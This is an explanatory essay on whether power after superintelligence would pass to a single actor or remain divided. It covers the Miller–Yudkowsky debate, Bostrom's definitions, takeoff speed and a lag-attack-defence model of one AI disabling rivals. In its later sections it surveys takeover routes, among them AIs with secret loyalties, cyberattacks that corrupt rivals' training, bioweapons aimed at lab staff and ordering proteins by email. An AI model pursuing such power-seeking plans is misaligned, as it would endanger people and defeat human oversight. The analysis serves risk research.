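# Singleton and multipolar futures after superintelligence, and the case for decentralising power

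## The disagreement between Miller and Yudkowsky, and the background to it

If people build machines far more capable than themselves, power over the world may pass to one actor or stay divided among many. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the first outcome a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Most writers call the second a multipolar world. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about which outcome is more likely and which is worse, and this leads them to favour very different policies. Some want a worldwide ban on building such machines, while others want many different AIs in many hands so that none of them can rule.

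In September 2025 the Foresight Institute released "Similar premises, opposite conclusions", a four-hour conversation between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who favours the ban, and Mark S. Miller, who favours dispersed power. The institute is a non-profit that has promoted nanotechnology and other ambitious technologies since the 1980s.

Miller is a computer scientist who has spent much of his career on how programs that have no reason to trust each other can work together. According to Foresight Institute's *Mark Miller*, he was the main designer of E, a programming language in which a program can act only on what another program has explicitly handed to it, and he worked as a research scientist at Google. He founded the software company Agoric. A conference biography, SPLASH's *Mark Miller*, calls him an early cypherpunk, one of the programmers who spread strong encryption in the 1990s while the US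 government was trying to restrict it. In a talk at a Foresight event, *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024* (2025), he offered that campaign as a model for AI, arguing that if programmers write the code and get it into wide use, governments will have to accept it.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's profile of him, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes him as a founding researcher of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction, according to the summary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

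Miller is a senior fellow of the Foresight Institute and had written a book with the moderator, Foresight's co-founder Christine Peterson.

### What they share and where they part

Foresight Institute's *ASI Risks* reports that both men want AI to benefit humanity without threatening its existence. They also start from a similar view of the danger. Miller said in the *Fireside chat* that the world will contain superintelligences whose minds work very differently from human ones, and that things could go very badly if those that mean harm gain the power to do it. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's published views.

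Yudkowsky concludes that states should sign a treaty banning anyone from building superintelligence. Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* quotes a summary of Miller's reply without naming its source. In that summary, Miller argues that "such a pause would make an ASI singleton more likely" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) and that a singleton is the greatest danger of all. The Foresight Institute describes his position more mildly on its own episode page, where he favours decentralising power and preserving human institutions as AI develops.

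In the *Fireside chat* Miller recalled that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) helped provoke him into the work that led to his own book with Peterson, though he had held the underlying view since the 1980s. He took two claims from Bostrom, warning that he was exaggerating them for clarity. One was that the first superintelligence would gain complete and permanent power over the world. The other was that philosophers should therefore work out what to put in its utility function, the formula by which it ranks outcomes, so that it would be a kind dictator. Miller found this totalitarian. He also thought it ignored people's long experience of living with large institutions, which are powerful agents that do not think like a person and can turn on people. Over the last few centuries, he argued, people have learned to restrain these institutions by dividing power, using devices ranging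 from the separation of powers to double-entry bookkeeping.

Miller's complaint is out of date as a criticism of Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky did once describe the task as "constructing superintelligences that want outcomes that are high-value", in an essay that Miller and his co-authors quote in the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, and that is close to the project Miller attacks. But *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would forbid every party to develop superintelligence and oblige it to stop anyone within its borders from doing so. The phrase "present conditions" in the preamble leaves room for a later attempt, but in the meantime nobody would be writing a utility function for a world ruler. Miller's case against the treaty therefore has to rest on its side effects, such as who would enforce it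 and who would break it, rather than on its aim.

### Where Miller's arguments are on record

The episode pages describe the debate in a few paragraphs, and the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces a timed list of topics. According to the list, nearly an hour, from about minute 15 to minute 75, went to the nature of intelligence and how far human organisations have it. One heading in that part is the "Kasparov vs the world experiment", presumably the 1999 internet game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a crowd of tens of thousands who voted on each move. Another half hour, starting near the two-hour mark, went to whether a coalition might form that excludes humans and what bargaining power its members would have. Computer security came next, and the last topic before the closing remarks was the comparison with nuclear weapons.

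A list of headings cannot show who made which argument, or whose arguments were stronger. The Kasparov game, for example, could be cited for or against collective intelligence, since the crowd played well but lost.

Miller explains his reasoning in other work, most fully in *Gaming the Future* (Foresight Institute, 2022), which he wrote with Peterson and Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive. Its chapter on AI is *Welcome New Players*. Because all three wrote and later revised the book, we can't be certain that any given sentence is Miller's own.

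Some recorded talks are Miller's alone. Foresight Institute's *Civilization as relevant superintelligence*, from May 2018, starts from the observation that people have experience in aligning organisations with their goals, even if they do not yet know how to align AI. In Foresight Institute's *Paperclips and Pyramids*, he treats the risk of one entity gaining unchecked power as more pressing than the usual AI disaster stories, and adds that dispersing power does not solve the problem unless institutions have the right structure. The *Fireside chat* is the most useful of the three because it has a transcript. However, the transcript is garbled in places, and the site that hosts it gives Miller the job title of a different Mark Miller, an executive at the satellite company Viasat. The transcript is good evidence of his line of thought but not of his exact words. All three talks came before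 the debate, so they cannot show how he answered Yudkowsky's objections there or whether he conceded any.

### Four ideas the argument depends on

A **superintelligence** is an AI, or a system of AIs, far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. An AI would qualify if it could run a drug company and do the chemistry, trial statistics, patent law and negotiations with regulators better than the best human in each field. A chess program that no person can beat does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Writers at MIRI tend to define superintelligence in terms of power. *The Problem* refers to AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones", and the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

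Duettmann, Miller and Peterson use "superintelligence" more loosely. They consider civilisation already a superintelligence because it combines the minds of people and institutions into something better at solving problems than any of its members. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl similarly ascribes superintelligence to religious, governmental and corporate systems. His example is Kaizen, the Japanese practice in which factory workers who learned more about the whole production process became better at improving their own step of it.

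The two usages mean different things. A car factory of that kind beats any of its workers at making cars but cannot run without them, whereas an AI in MIRI's sense might need no people at all. How much we can learn about AI from the history of institutions depends heavily on whether that difference matters, which may be why the debaters spent so long on it.

**Alignment** is the match between what an AI pursues and what the people it affects or serves want. Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer" is the best-known illustration of a failure. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* describes a version in which a very powerful AI has the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, but it can never be quite certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking and eventually converts the solar system into equipment for counting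 paperclips. This happens because the goal left out everything else that people care about, even though nothing malfunctioned and nobody meant any harm.

Miller does not believe anyone can write all of that down. In the *Fireside chat* he dismissed the search for a grand formula of human benefit and recommended work on alignment "in the small", such as making sure that a person who authorises an action on a computer understands what the action will do.

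**Recursive self-improvement** is when AIs design better AIs, which then design better ones still. It can turn a small lead into a large one, depending on how quickly further improvements get harder. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI takes 100 days to design a successor that works twice as fast. The successor needs 50 days for the next step, and the one after that needs 25. The total never passes 200 days, however many generations follow, and a developer with a month's head start is soon too far ahead to catch. If each improvement also takes twice as much work as the one before, the extra speed and the extra work cancel out. Every generation then takes 100 days, and a rival who is a month behind stays a month behind.

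People who expect a singleton usually assume something like the first case. *The Problem* leans towards it, saying that systems with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks a multipolar outcome is more probable, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware runs into physical limits and competitors are close together. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson accept that AI may automate much of AI research, but they expect a whole industry to get faster at producing specialised services, where others imagine a single machine rewriting itself.

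In a **coordination problem**, parties each acting in their own interest help bring about a result that all of them like less than another available one. The Foresight Institute chapter describes an arms race this way. Both sides pay for every round, at most one of them wins, and the cost can be far higher than the prize, yet neither can simply opt out, because the other's weapons threaten it. AI developers who would all prefer a slower and more careful pace face the same problem if each expects the others to press on.

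A treaty could end the race, and so could a singleton, since a supreme actor has nobody to race against. The chapter instead favours separating the competition for intelligence from the violent use of intelligence. It describes competition to build better AI services as ordinary economic rivalry from which everyone can gain, so long as no party can use the results to attack the rest.

### AI in late 2026

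As of December 2026, nobody has built a superintelligence. But the leading AI systems can work for long stretches on their own, and they have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. The companies that make them also use them for a growing part of their own research, which is an early and partial form of the loop just described.

A few companies lead the field. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds "get to decide almost everything". Such a world would have several competing firms, but power might still be far less widely spread than Miller wants.

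Estimates of the danger vary widely, even from the same person. *The Problem* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as calling 10% a reasonable number for the chance of human extinction within twenty years, but also as saying he actually thinks the risk is above 50%. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, but they have moved people to act. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out a fifteen-article international agreement to that end.

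### Three separate questions

Which outcome is likelier, which is better and what anyone should do now are separate questions. The likelihood of a singleton depends on how fast AIs can improve themselves, how far apart the leading developers are, and whether defenders can hold out against a stronger attacker. Whether a singleton would be better or worse than many powers depends on its goals, on whether anyone could correct it, and on how rival superintelligences would treat each other and the people living among them. Someone can therefore think a singleton almost certain and dread it, or expect many powers and dread that more, because the powers might race or fight one another to ruin.

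Answering those two questions also doesn't settle what to do. Policies change the odds of each outcome, and one option is to build no superintelligence for now, which would produce neither.

Miller's position depends on three claims: that a singleton is avoidable, that it is the worst danger, and that the way to avoid it is to bring many AIs into institutions that already divide power among people. He could be right about the second and wrong about the first or third. Yudkowsky's position depends much less on how a singleton compares with a multipolar future. If superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, then until those methods improve, it makes little difference to people alive today whether there is one superintelligence or many.

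## What counts as a singleton and what counts as multipolar

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) took "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, and used it for a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It could also effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and who holds which territory.

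An actor with only one of these powers is not a singleton. A country with enough nuclear weapons may deter every invader, but it cannot set its neighbours' taxes. A world body might set taxes everywhere even though a few large states could shut it down.

Whether something counts as a singleton also depends on who is within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies or aliens were close enough to interfere with it. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect each other.

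"Unipolar" has a weaker meaning in political science than in most writing about AI. In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro (2011) called the international system after the Cold War unipolar, partly because the United States spent 80% as much on military research and development alone as China spent on its entire defence. Yet Monteiro argued that such a state cannot easily use its power to get what it wants peacefully. The United States could not, for example, take away Russia's nuclear weapons or stop North Korea from building its own. Writers on AI usually call a world unipolar only if one actor holds decisive power, which is much closer to a singleton. American primacy is therefore weak evidence about how a singleton would behave.

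### A dictator, a republic or a moral code

Bostrom's examples of singletons vary widely. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be one. A friendly superintelligent machine would be one if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. So would a "transcending upload", a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent, if it came to dominate the world.

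Other examples have no ruler. In one, a moral code tells its followers to favour one another. Suppose companies that follow the code trade only with each other. An outsider loses little when one company in ten follows the code, but loses most of its customers when nine in ten do, which gives it a strong reason to join. The code could spread to everyone this way if its followers can detect and punish cheating. Bostrom would call the result a singleton if the code prescribed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour towards some goal.

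He also imagines that all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to hold fundamentally the same values. Those values and everyone who held them would together form an agency in his broad sense. This example fits his own definition poorly. People who agree today may have descendants who disagree, and agreement alone gives nobody the means to stop them. A world of shared values could prevent threats to its supremacy only if it had some way to keep those values shared.

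A singleton need not be tyrannical or even govern much. According to Bostrom, it could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide what it does. A superintelligent machine might guarantee security and otherwise stay so far in the background that people hardly noticed it. It might even increase the diversity within its domain if that served its goals. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would share the faults of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity and micromanagement. But the definition also allows a harmful singleton. LessWrong's *Singleton* (2020), an entry on a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, points out that a singleton might wipe out civilisation on coming to power.

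Bostrom puts such different arrangements under one name because all of them could solve global coordination problems.

### Narrower uses of the word

Many writers on AI reserve "singleton" for a machine. In the AI chapter of *Gaming the Future*, Foresight Institute describes an "AGI singleton" as an AGI that displaces human civilisation as the main framework for intelligence and dominates the world. AGI (artificial general intelligence) sometimes means human-level AI, though the chapter notes that many people expect such an AI to surpass that level. Millidge uses "singleton" for one ultimate AGI that controls everything. Neither usage covers a democratic world republic, which Bostrom says could be a singleton.

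Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, published in a Marine Corps University journal, moves further from Bostrom's original definition. He quotes a later line in which Bostrom defines a singleton as "some form of agency" able to solve all major global coordination problems. But Zweibelson uses the word for an AI that takes over central decisions for an organisation or a society, and he imagines a war between those who have a working singleton and those still trying to build one. By Bostrom's definition, anyone who still has to fight a serious rival does not yet have a singleton.

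"Multipolar" is just as ambiguous. *Multipolar Scenarios* (2024), from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. If every country peacefully joined a federation that none could leave, nobody would have taken over, so the world would be multipolar by that definition and a singleton by Bostrom's. It is clearer to count the independent actors that hold decisive power, and by that standard the federation is unipolar.

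### Counting developers, systems and centres of power

Two people who predict "many AIs" may be counting different things. One may mean that many organisations will build advanced AI, another that many AI systems will exist, and a third that many independent centres of power will survive. A centre of power is independent if nobody else can overrule it without its consent or a serious fight. Whether people or machines hold the power is a separate matter again, as some invented worlds show:

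| World | Developers | AI systems | Independent centres of power | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A world dictator commands AIs from a dozen companies | A dozen | Millions | One | A person |
| Rival companies' AIs merge their plans and take over | Several | Several | One | Machines |
| A thousand governments and firms run copies of the same model for their own ends | One | One model, many copies | About a thousand | People |
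| Many AIs trade and compete, and people own nothing | Many | Many | Many | Machines |

The dictator's position is an extreme version of a danger described in Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's analysis of AI-enabled coups, which Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* draws on. They warn that AI systems could be loyal to an individual leader instead of to institutions, and that some could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. An observer might then count millions of systems and a dozen suppliers and not notice that they all obeyed one person.

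The merger resembles an ending of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. As Millidge describes it, the leading American company's AI either takes over the world or forms a coalition with its Chinese rival to split the world. Millidge treats both outcomes as cases of the singleton view. The coalition fits Bostrom's definition only if neither AI could later break the deal and turn on the other.

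A single developer would not necessarily produce a singleton either. It might release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and thousands of independent organisations could then use it against each other.

The world in which people own nothing is fully multipolar, but people have no power in it. Anyone who wants people to keep a say in the future therefore has to argue for more than just having many AIs.

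### Hard cases

One AI model might run as a billion copies. The Foresight Institute chapter quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on an AI that takes over most of the world's computers, giving it "millions or billions of cooperating copies". Such copies would together be one centre of power if they all wanted the same state of the world, such as one with as many paperclips as possible, because no copy would have a reason to fight another. But identical copies can also have opposed aims, as when one acts for the buyer of a house and another for the seller.

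An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, counts humanity as a singleton if humanity behaves roughly like a coherent agent. A billion copies of an AI would pass a similar test if they acted together whenever control of the world was at stake, even if they spent most days haggling against each other over house prices for their users. Outsiders would find this difficult to judge, because years of genuine competition over house prices would not show which side the copies would take in a conflict with people.

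Two rival superpowers with superintelligent AIs are not a singleton, however weak everyone else is. Each may be secure at home, but neither can remove the other. Bostrom allows for several singletons only if they are out of contact with each other, and two powers on one planet are always in contact. People in smaller countries might not notice much difference from living under a singleton, particularly if the two powers divided the world into zones and did not interfere in each other's zones.

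Rivals could also become a singleton by agreement. Programs can inspect each other's code in a way that people cannot inspect each other's minds, and the Foresight chapter suggests that AIs might use this to make unusually strong commitments. If the AIs of ten companies each altered themselves so that they had to carry out a joint plan for the world and could never back out, only one decision-maker would remain, even if the companies went on trading under their own names. If any of the ten could still withdraw, they would have an alliance instead. The plan would also have to be broad, since a binding promise not to sabotage each other's data centres would leave ten independent powers in almost every other respect.

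A treaty body that can stop any AI project is harder to classify, because it would control one activity completely and most others not at all. If it only sent inspectors and relied on states to act on their reports, it would not be a singleton, since a large state could refuse. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty leaves at least some enforcement to states. If the body instead had its own forces and could shut down a data centre in any country, including the strongest, no AI could rise to challenge it, but it still could not set taxes or move borders.

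Bostrom counts his barely noticeable machine as a singleton, though it too might leave taxes and borders alone. A superintelligent machine that only keeps the peace does so little by choice and could do more at any time, whereas the treaty body could not do more as long as states controlled their own armies and budgets. To apply the definition sensibly, one has to consider what an agency could do as well as what it does.

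The hardest case to classify is a set of rules that nobody can change and that has no ruler behind it. Bostrom counts a moral code as a singleton only if it produces "effectively coordinated goal-oriented behavior". Rules that only forbid assault and theft seem to fall short of this, much as traffic law does not decide where anyone drives. Yet if nobody could ever break or repeal them, no challenger could succeed and the rules would determine who owns what, which looks much like the two powers in his definition. Bostrom's essay does not resolve whether such rules count. The answer depends on whether something can be an "agency" with no goal beyond keeping its own rules in force.

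### From one ruler to very many powers

A single AI that decides everything is at one end of a spectrum. A singleton that keeps the peace and leaves the rest to its inhabitants is close to that end, followed by a federation whose members govern most of their own affairs but cannot leave. If the members can leave and are strong enough to survive on their own, the world has several centres of power. A treaty body with its own forces but authority over only one technology would be somewhere near the boundary between a singleton and a multipolar world. The two superpowers are on the multipolar side of that boundary.

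Millidge divides the rest of the range into an "AI-oligopoly", in which a small number of AIs compete in a fairly stable balance, and a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many. Kokotajlo's picture of about ten AI minds deciding almost everything would be an oligopoly if those minds stayed independent. Game theory suits an oligopoly because each AI has to work out what each particular rival will do. In a fully diluted world no single AI matters much, so the tools economists and biologists use to study large populations are more suitable.

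The number of powers is only a rough guide to where a world belongs on this spectrum. If one of a thousand powers controlled nine-tenths of the weapons and computers, that world would be closer to a singleton than a world with three equal powers. The strength of the rules matters too. Millidge's diluted world contains a huge number of AIs. It could be an organised society with a market economy and rules that constrain them, or a struggle without such rules, in which they multiply until they exhaust the available resources.

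### Disputes about the word and Miller's framework

Some disagreements about singletons are partly about what the word means. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, while Millidge leans towards expecting many competing AIs. Bostrom sets no date, and a democratic federation would fulfil his prediction. Millidge is asking whether one AI will gain control during the race to build AI. Both could be right, because a century of competition among AIs could still end in a federation.

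Miller's position raises the same difficulty. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, another chapter of *Gaming the Future*, proposes an active shield, a system that detects attacks and responds automatically. Many parties would run it and watch one another, and if one part used force illegitimately, the others would combine to shut it down. The chapter compares this to a large blockchain such as Ethereum, a shared ledger maintained by many computers. Every participant is corruptible, but they check each other closely enough that a single set of rules should hold. The authors hope for "a neutral framework of rules where judgment is distributed".

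If the framework worked perfectly, nobody could overturn it, and it would govern who may use force anywhere on Earth. That is most of what Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires, even though no one would be in charge. The paper itself expresses a "great fear" that the shield would amount to a permanent military takeover.

The main objection in the Foresight Institute chapter on AI is to a single will at the top. The chapter says that political philosophers took centuries to get from asking who should rule to asking whether there must be a ruler. A note adds that civilisation has no utility function, because its institutions are a compromise among people with many different ends. A ruling machine could devote the planet's resources to one purpose, whereas nobody could make that decision for everyone else under the kind of framework the chapter favours. Bostrom's term may well cover both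 arrangements, but they differ enough that people who dread the first can consistently work for the second.

It is less clear how firmly the rules should bind later generations. The book's closing chapter, *Iterate the Game*, concedes that a physical enforcement mechanism departs from the book's usual preference for order that emerges without a designer. It asks whether this makes the mistake the book warns against, locking in the future, and replies that doing nothing might leave later generations with no choices at all. The chapter also predicts that future intelligences will design their own arrangements, and says the rules handed down to them should be good enough that they gain more by keeping the rules than by trying to overthrow them.

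If later players could overthrow the rules, the framework would not be a singleton, because it could not prevent every threat to itself. For the same reason, it could not guarantee that no superintelligence would ever seize power. Its survival would depend on the strongest players still thinking the rules worth keeping, and on none of them becoming strong enough to do without the others.

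## Whether the first superintelligence could overpower all rivals

An actor strong enough to do without everyone else has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. According to Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the phrase means technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom thought the first project to build a superintelligence could plausibly gain one. His reasoning comes down to four premises:

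1. Once an AI is about as capable as a person, it can improve itself quickly.
2. When this happens, one project will be well ahead of the next.
3. The leader can turn its lead in intelligence into power over everyone else before they catch up.
4. The leader will want to.

If all four premises hold, the first superintelligence becomes a singleton, or makes its owners one. The premises trade off against one another. For example, a leader needs a long head start if it improves slowly, but hardly any if it can disable its rivals within days.

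### How fast an AI could improve itself

Bostrom's account of speed depends on what he calls the crossover, the point after which an AI does most of the work of improving itself. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the guide to the chapter on speed, he calls the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

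Millidge traces the expectation that AI will quickly become superintelligent to an assumption in Yudkowsky's early work that an AI would think at roughly the clock speed of a computer chip, or billions of steps a second. Today's models produce at most a few thousand words or word fragments a second. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, and new chips and power supplies also take time to build.

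His test is whether the time an AI takes to double its capability is much shorter than its lead over its nearest competitor. If the leader is three months ahead and both improve at the same rate, doubling every four months makes the leader about 1.7 times as capable as its rival. Doubling every week makes it about 8,000 times as capable.

Diminishing returns would slow the doubling, though Millidge's evidence for them is circumstantial. Each equal reduction in a model's error rate takes about twice the resources of the last. Better algorithms seem to bring a roughly constant percentage gain each year, even though the people and money behind them have grown very fast. He also gives computer chips as a counterexample, since they improved exponentially for decades and, as far as he knows, the investment and staff behind them did not grow to match.

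He leans only weakly against an explosion. An AI might learn new skills while running, as people do, or rewrite the ordinary software around its neural network, and neither would require months of retraining. The evidence also comes from human research, so it shows that the problems get harder, but not how quickly a very large number of tireless AI researchers would solve them.

Yudkowsky's argument can hold even if self-improvement is slower, because a burst of two years is enough if no rival is close behind. In a 2008 list of his positions, printed in the book of his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he wrote that a two-year burst of self-improvement (a "foom", as he and Hanson called it) would "still carry the weight of the argument".

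### Whether one project would be far ahead

Hanson, who had worked in AI research for nine years, did not think anybody would get far enough ahead to overpower all rivals. He debated Yudkowsky in blog posts in 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011 (*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). He told the Jane Street audience that the key question was how local change would be at the start, rather than how fast it might eventually become. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of the scenario he doubts, in which one AI and a small team begin with "resources that are tiny on a global scale" and find a big innovation in the AI's architecture.

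Hanson thinks innovation rarely works like this. In his view, progress usually comes from a few good ideas and a lot of detail, which many people work out in many places. He cited Eurisko, a self-modifying program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. It improved for a while and then stalled, and Lenat concluded that it didn't know enough. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat had spent the next fifteen years putting knowledge into another program, Cyc, which had not taken off either.

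Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture and deep insight, so the last missing piece could make an enormous difference. He compared this to dialling a phone number, which doesn't work if only 90% of the digits are right. Similarly, a chimpanzee's brain is close to a human one, but a chimpanzee is nowhere near being a scientist. Hanson instead attributed the gap between the species to social life, since humans had learned to work together.

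Neither man foresaw how the leading AI systems would be built. Large companies built them with huge amounts of hardware and data, which favours Hanson's view of who can afford to build AI over the picture of a small team in a basement. But the systems learned from that data by a fairly general method, without anyone entering their knowledge piece by piece as Lenat did with Cyc. This favours Yudkowsky's view of what intelligence is made of.

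In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson broke the scenario into three parts: a sudden jump in technology, a technology that improves abilities across the board, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for a long time. He called each quite rare. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three occurring together would be one in a thousand. But a reader pointed out that the first two probably go together, because an AI able to improve itself would likely progress in jumps. If they always did, the chance of all three would rise to one in a hundred.

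A project might also get far ahead without a sudden jump. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagined several projects that each choose which discoveries to publish and which to hoard. Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a year and hoards them all, while nine rivals make 10 each and publish half. After a year the leader can use its own 12 and the 45 that others published, 57 in total. Each rival can use only 50. The leader made just 12 of the year's 102 discoveries, yet its lead grows by seven every year.

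Kokotajlo then asked how much such a lead would matter if AI drove progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. A lead of three years at the slower speed, or about four months at the faster one, would equal thirty years of industrial progress. He believed that at several points in the last three centuries, one state could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. He put the chance of a project gaining a decisive advantage under these conditions at 30% or more.

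The obvious difficulty is keeping the leader's discoveries secret. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo replied that a company leaks less than a national economy, and that the Soviet Union, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. His model also depends on the leader's nine rivals publishing work that it can use. If they pooled their work and shut the leader out, they would have 90 discoveries a year to its 12. Kokotajlo doubted that they would manage this, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face.

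### Turning a lead into power

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, dissented in a contribution to Grace's guide. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group gains more by selling an invention than by hiding it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everybody else, which he thought unlikely.

A project with a budget of a billion dollars would need a ten-thousandfold jump to reach ten trillion, but a company that spends a hundred billion would need only a hundredfold jump. The largest AI companies have grown far beyond the team Christiano had in mind, so his argument is weaker against them than it was in 2014.

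A reader of the guide objected that a project need not outproduce the world, because it could overpower just the armies that mattered or steal what others made. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize the assets of a firm that had grown too rich than the firm was to steal from others.

Millidge considers how an AI could disable its competitors. The quickest way is a cyberattack on the companies training them, which could delete their models or plant small, hard-to-trace errors that spoil the training. A biological weapon aimed at their staff might take weeks to months to prepare. Winning elections or cornering the market for chips would probably take longer than the gap between competitors in a close race. He thinks cyber defence generally has the advantage over attack at present, but suspects that a full superintelligence would be very good at attacking.

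Somebody in the Jane Street audience doubted that quick thinking could make up for slow factories. Yudkowsky answered that an AI would not have to use human factories. He said it could email a DNA sequence to a commercial laboratory and have the matching proteins within 72 hours, as a first step towards building its own tools. His example shows how one step might be quick, but each later step towards world power would need its own experiments, and some of those might take months however clever the experimenter is.

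Some of Grace's readers cited the Spanish conquests as a precedent, since a few hundred men brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. Others pointed out that the invaders were also helped by disease and many local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. The precedent shows that a small party can win without outproducing its opponents, though the Spanish faced no rival conquerors with equal weapons.

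#### Coalitions against the leader

A leader might overpower its rivals gradually, without a single decisive blow. Millidge compares the danger to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a player with slightly more land gets more people and more science, and then takes still more land. Large human organisations lose some of this advantage because their members communicate badly and pursue their own interests. A large AI system might largely avoid both problems and so keep growing for longer.

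He still expects several powers, and his reason comes from the same games. When people play each other, the weaker players ally against the leader, who could beat any one of them but not several at once, so the contest tends to settle into two balanced alliances. He admits that games exaggerate this, because players can talk to each other instantly and care only about winning. He suggests that for most of history empires stopped growing because of internal troubles, and that coalitions became the main obstacle only around the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

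A coalition also needs time to notice the threat and organise. Millidge's argument is convincing if the rival grows stronger over several years, but if it can wreck every competitor's data centre in a week, the coalition would have to exist and have working defences before the attack.

Even a stable balance on Earth might not last. Millidge identifies the settlement of space as a second moment at which one AI could get far ahead of the others. If defenders have the advantage over interstellar distances, an AI that stopped the others from launching probes could end up with most of the universe without conquering them on Earth.

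### Whether the leader would attack

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not use it to conquer the world. According to Grace, Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton. One of her readers suggested this was because a government facing equal odds of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably not gamble, whereas an AI that did not mind risk might.

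Grace questioned whether a very capable AI would be a single strategic actor, since thousands of organisations might run copies of it for their own ends. A project run by people might also hold back. Kokotajlo imagined one using its lead to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

A leader with no wish to rule might still attack out of fear of being overtaken. But according to *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, if defending is easier than attacking, building defences makes at least as much sense as striking first.

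### The lag-attack-defence model

Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, turned these considerations into a simple model. It concerns AIs that seek power and plan strategically, and it measures everything in time:

- **Takeoff time** runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is acting on its own and able to plan an attack or a defence.
- **Lag time** is how long after the first AI's takeoff begins the second one's does.
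- **Attack time** is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time** is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and put in place a defence.

An attack permanently disables any rival that has no defence yet. The first AI can strike once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The second starts late, so its defence is ready only after the lag time, its own takeoff time and its defence time. One actor wins if

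takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence.

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

attack < lag + defence.

So a rival that can build a defence as fast as the leader can build an attack still loses, because it started later.

Nobody knows the three times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation (SD). They work out two cases, which are easiest to picture in days, though any unit would work.

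| | Lag | Attack | Defence | Chance of one winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | Nearly 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | About 0.003 |

In the top row, lag plus defence comes to 63 days and the attack takes 6, so the attacker has 57 days to spare. The combined standard deviation is √(3² + 1² + 1²), or about 3.3 days, so the attack would fail only if the timings went against the attacker by more than 17 standard deviations. In the bottom row, the attack takes 30 days and the defence is ready after 18, so the attacker is 12 days too late. The combined standard deviation is about 4.4 days, so the attack would succeed only if the timings favoured the attacker by at least about 2.75 standard deviations, which happens roughly three times in a thousand.

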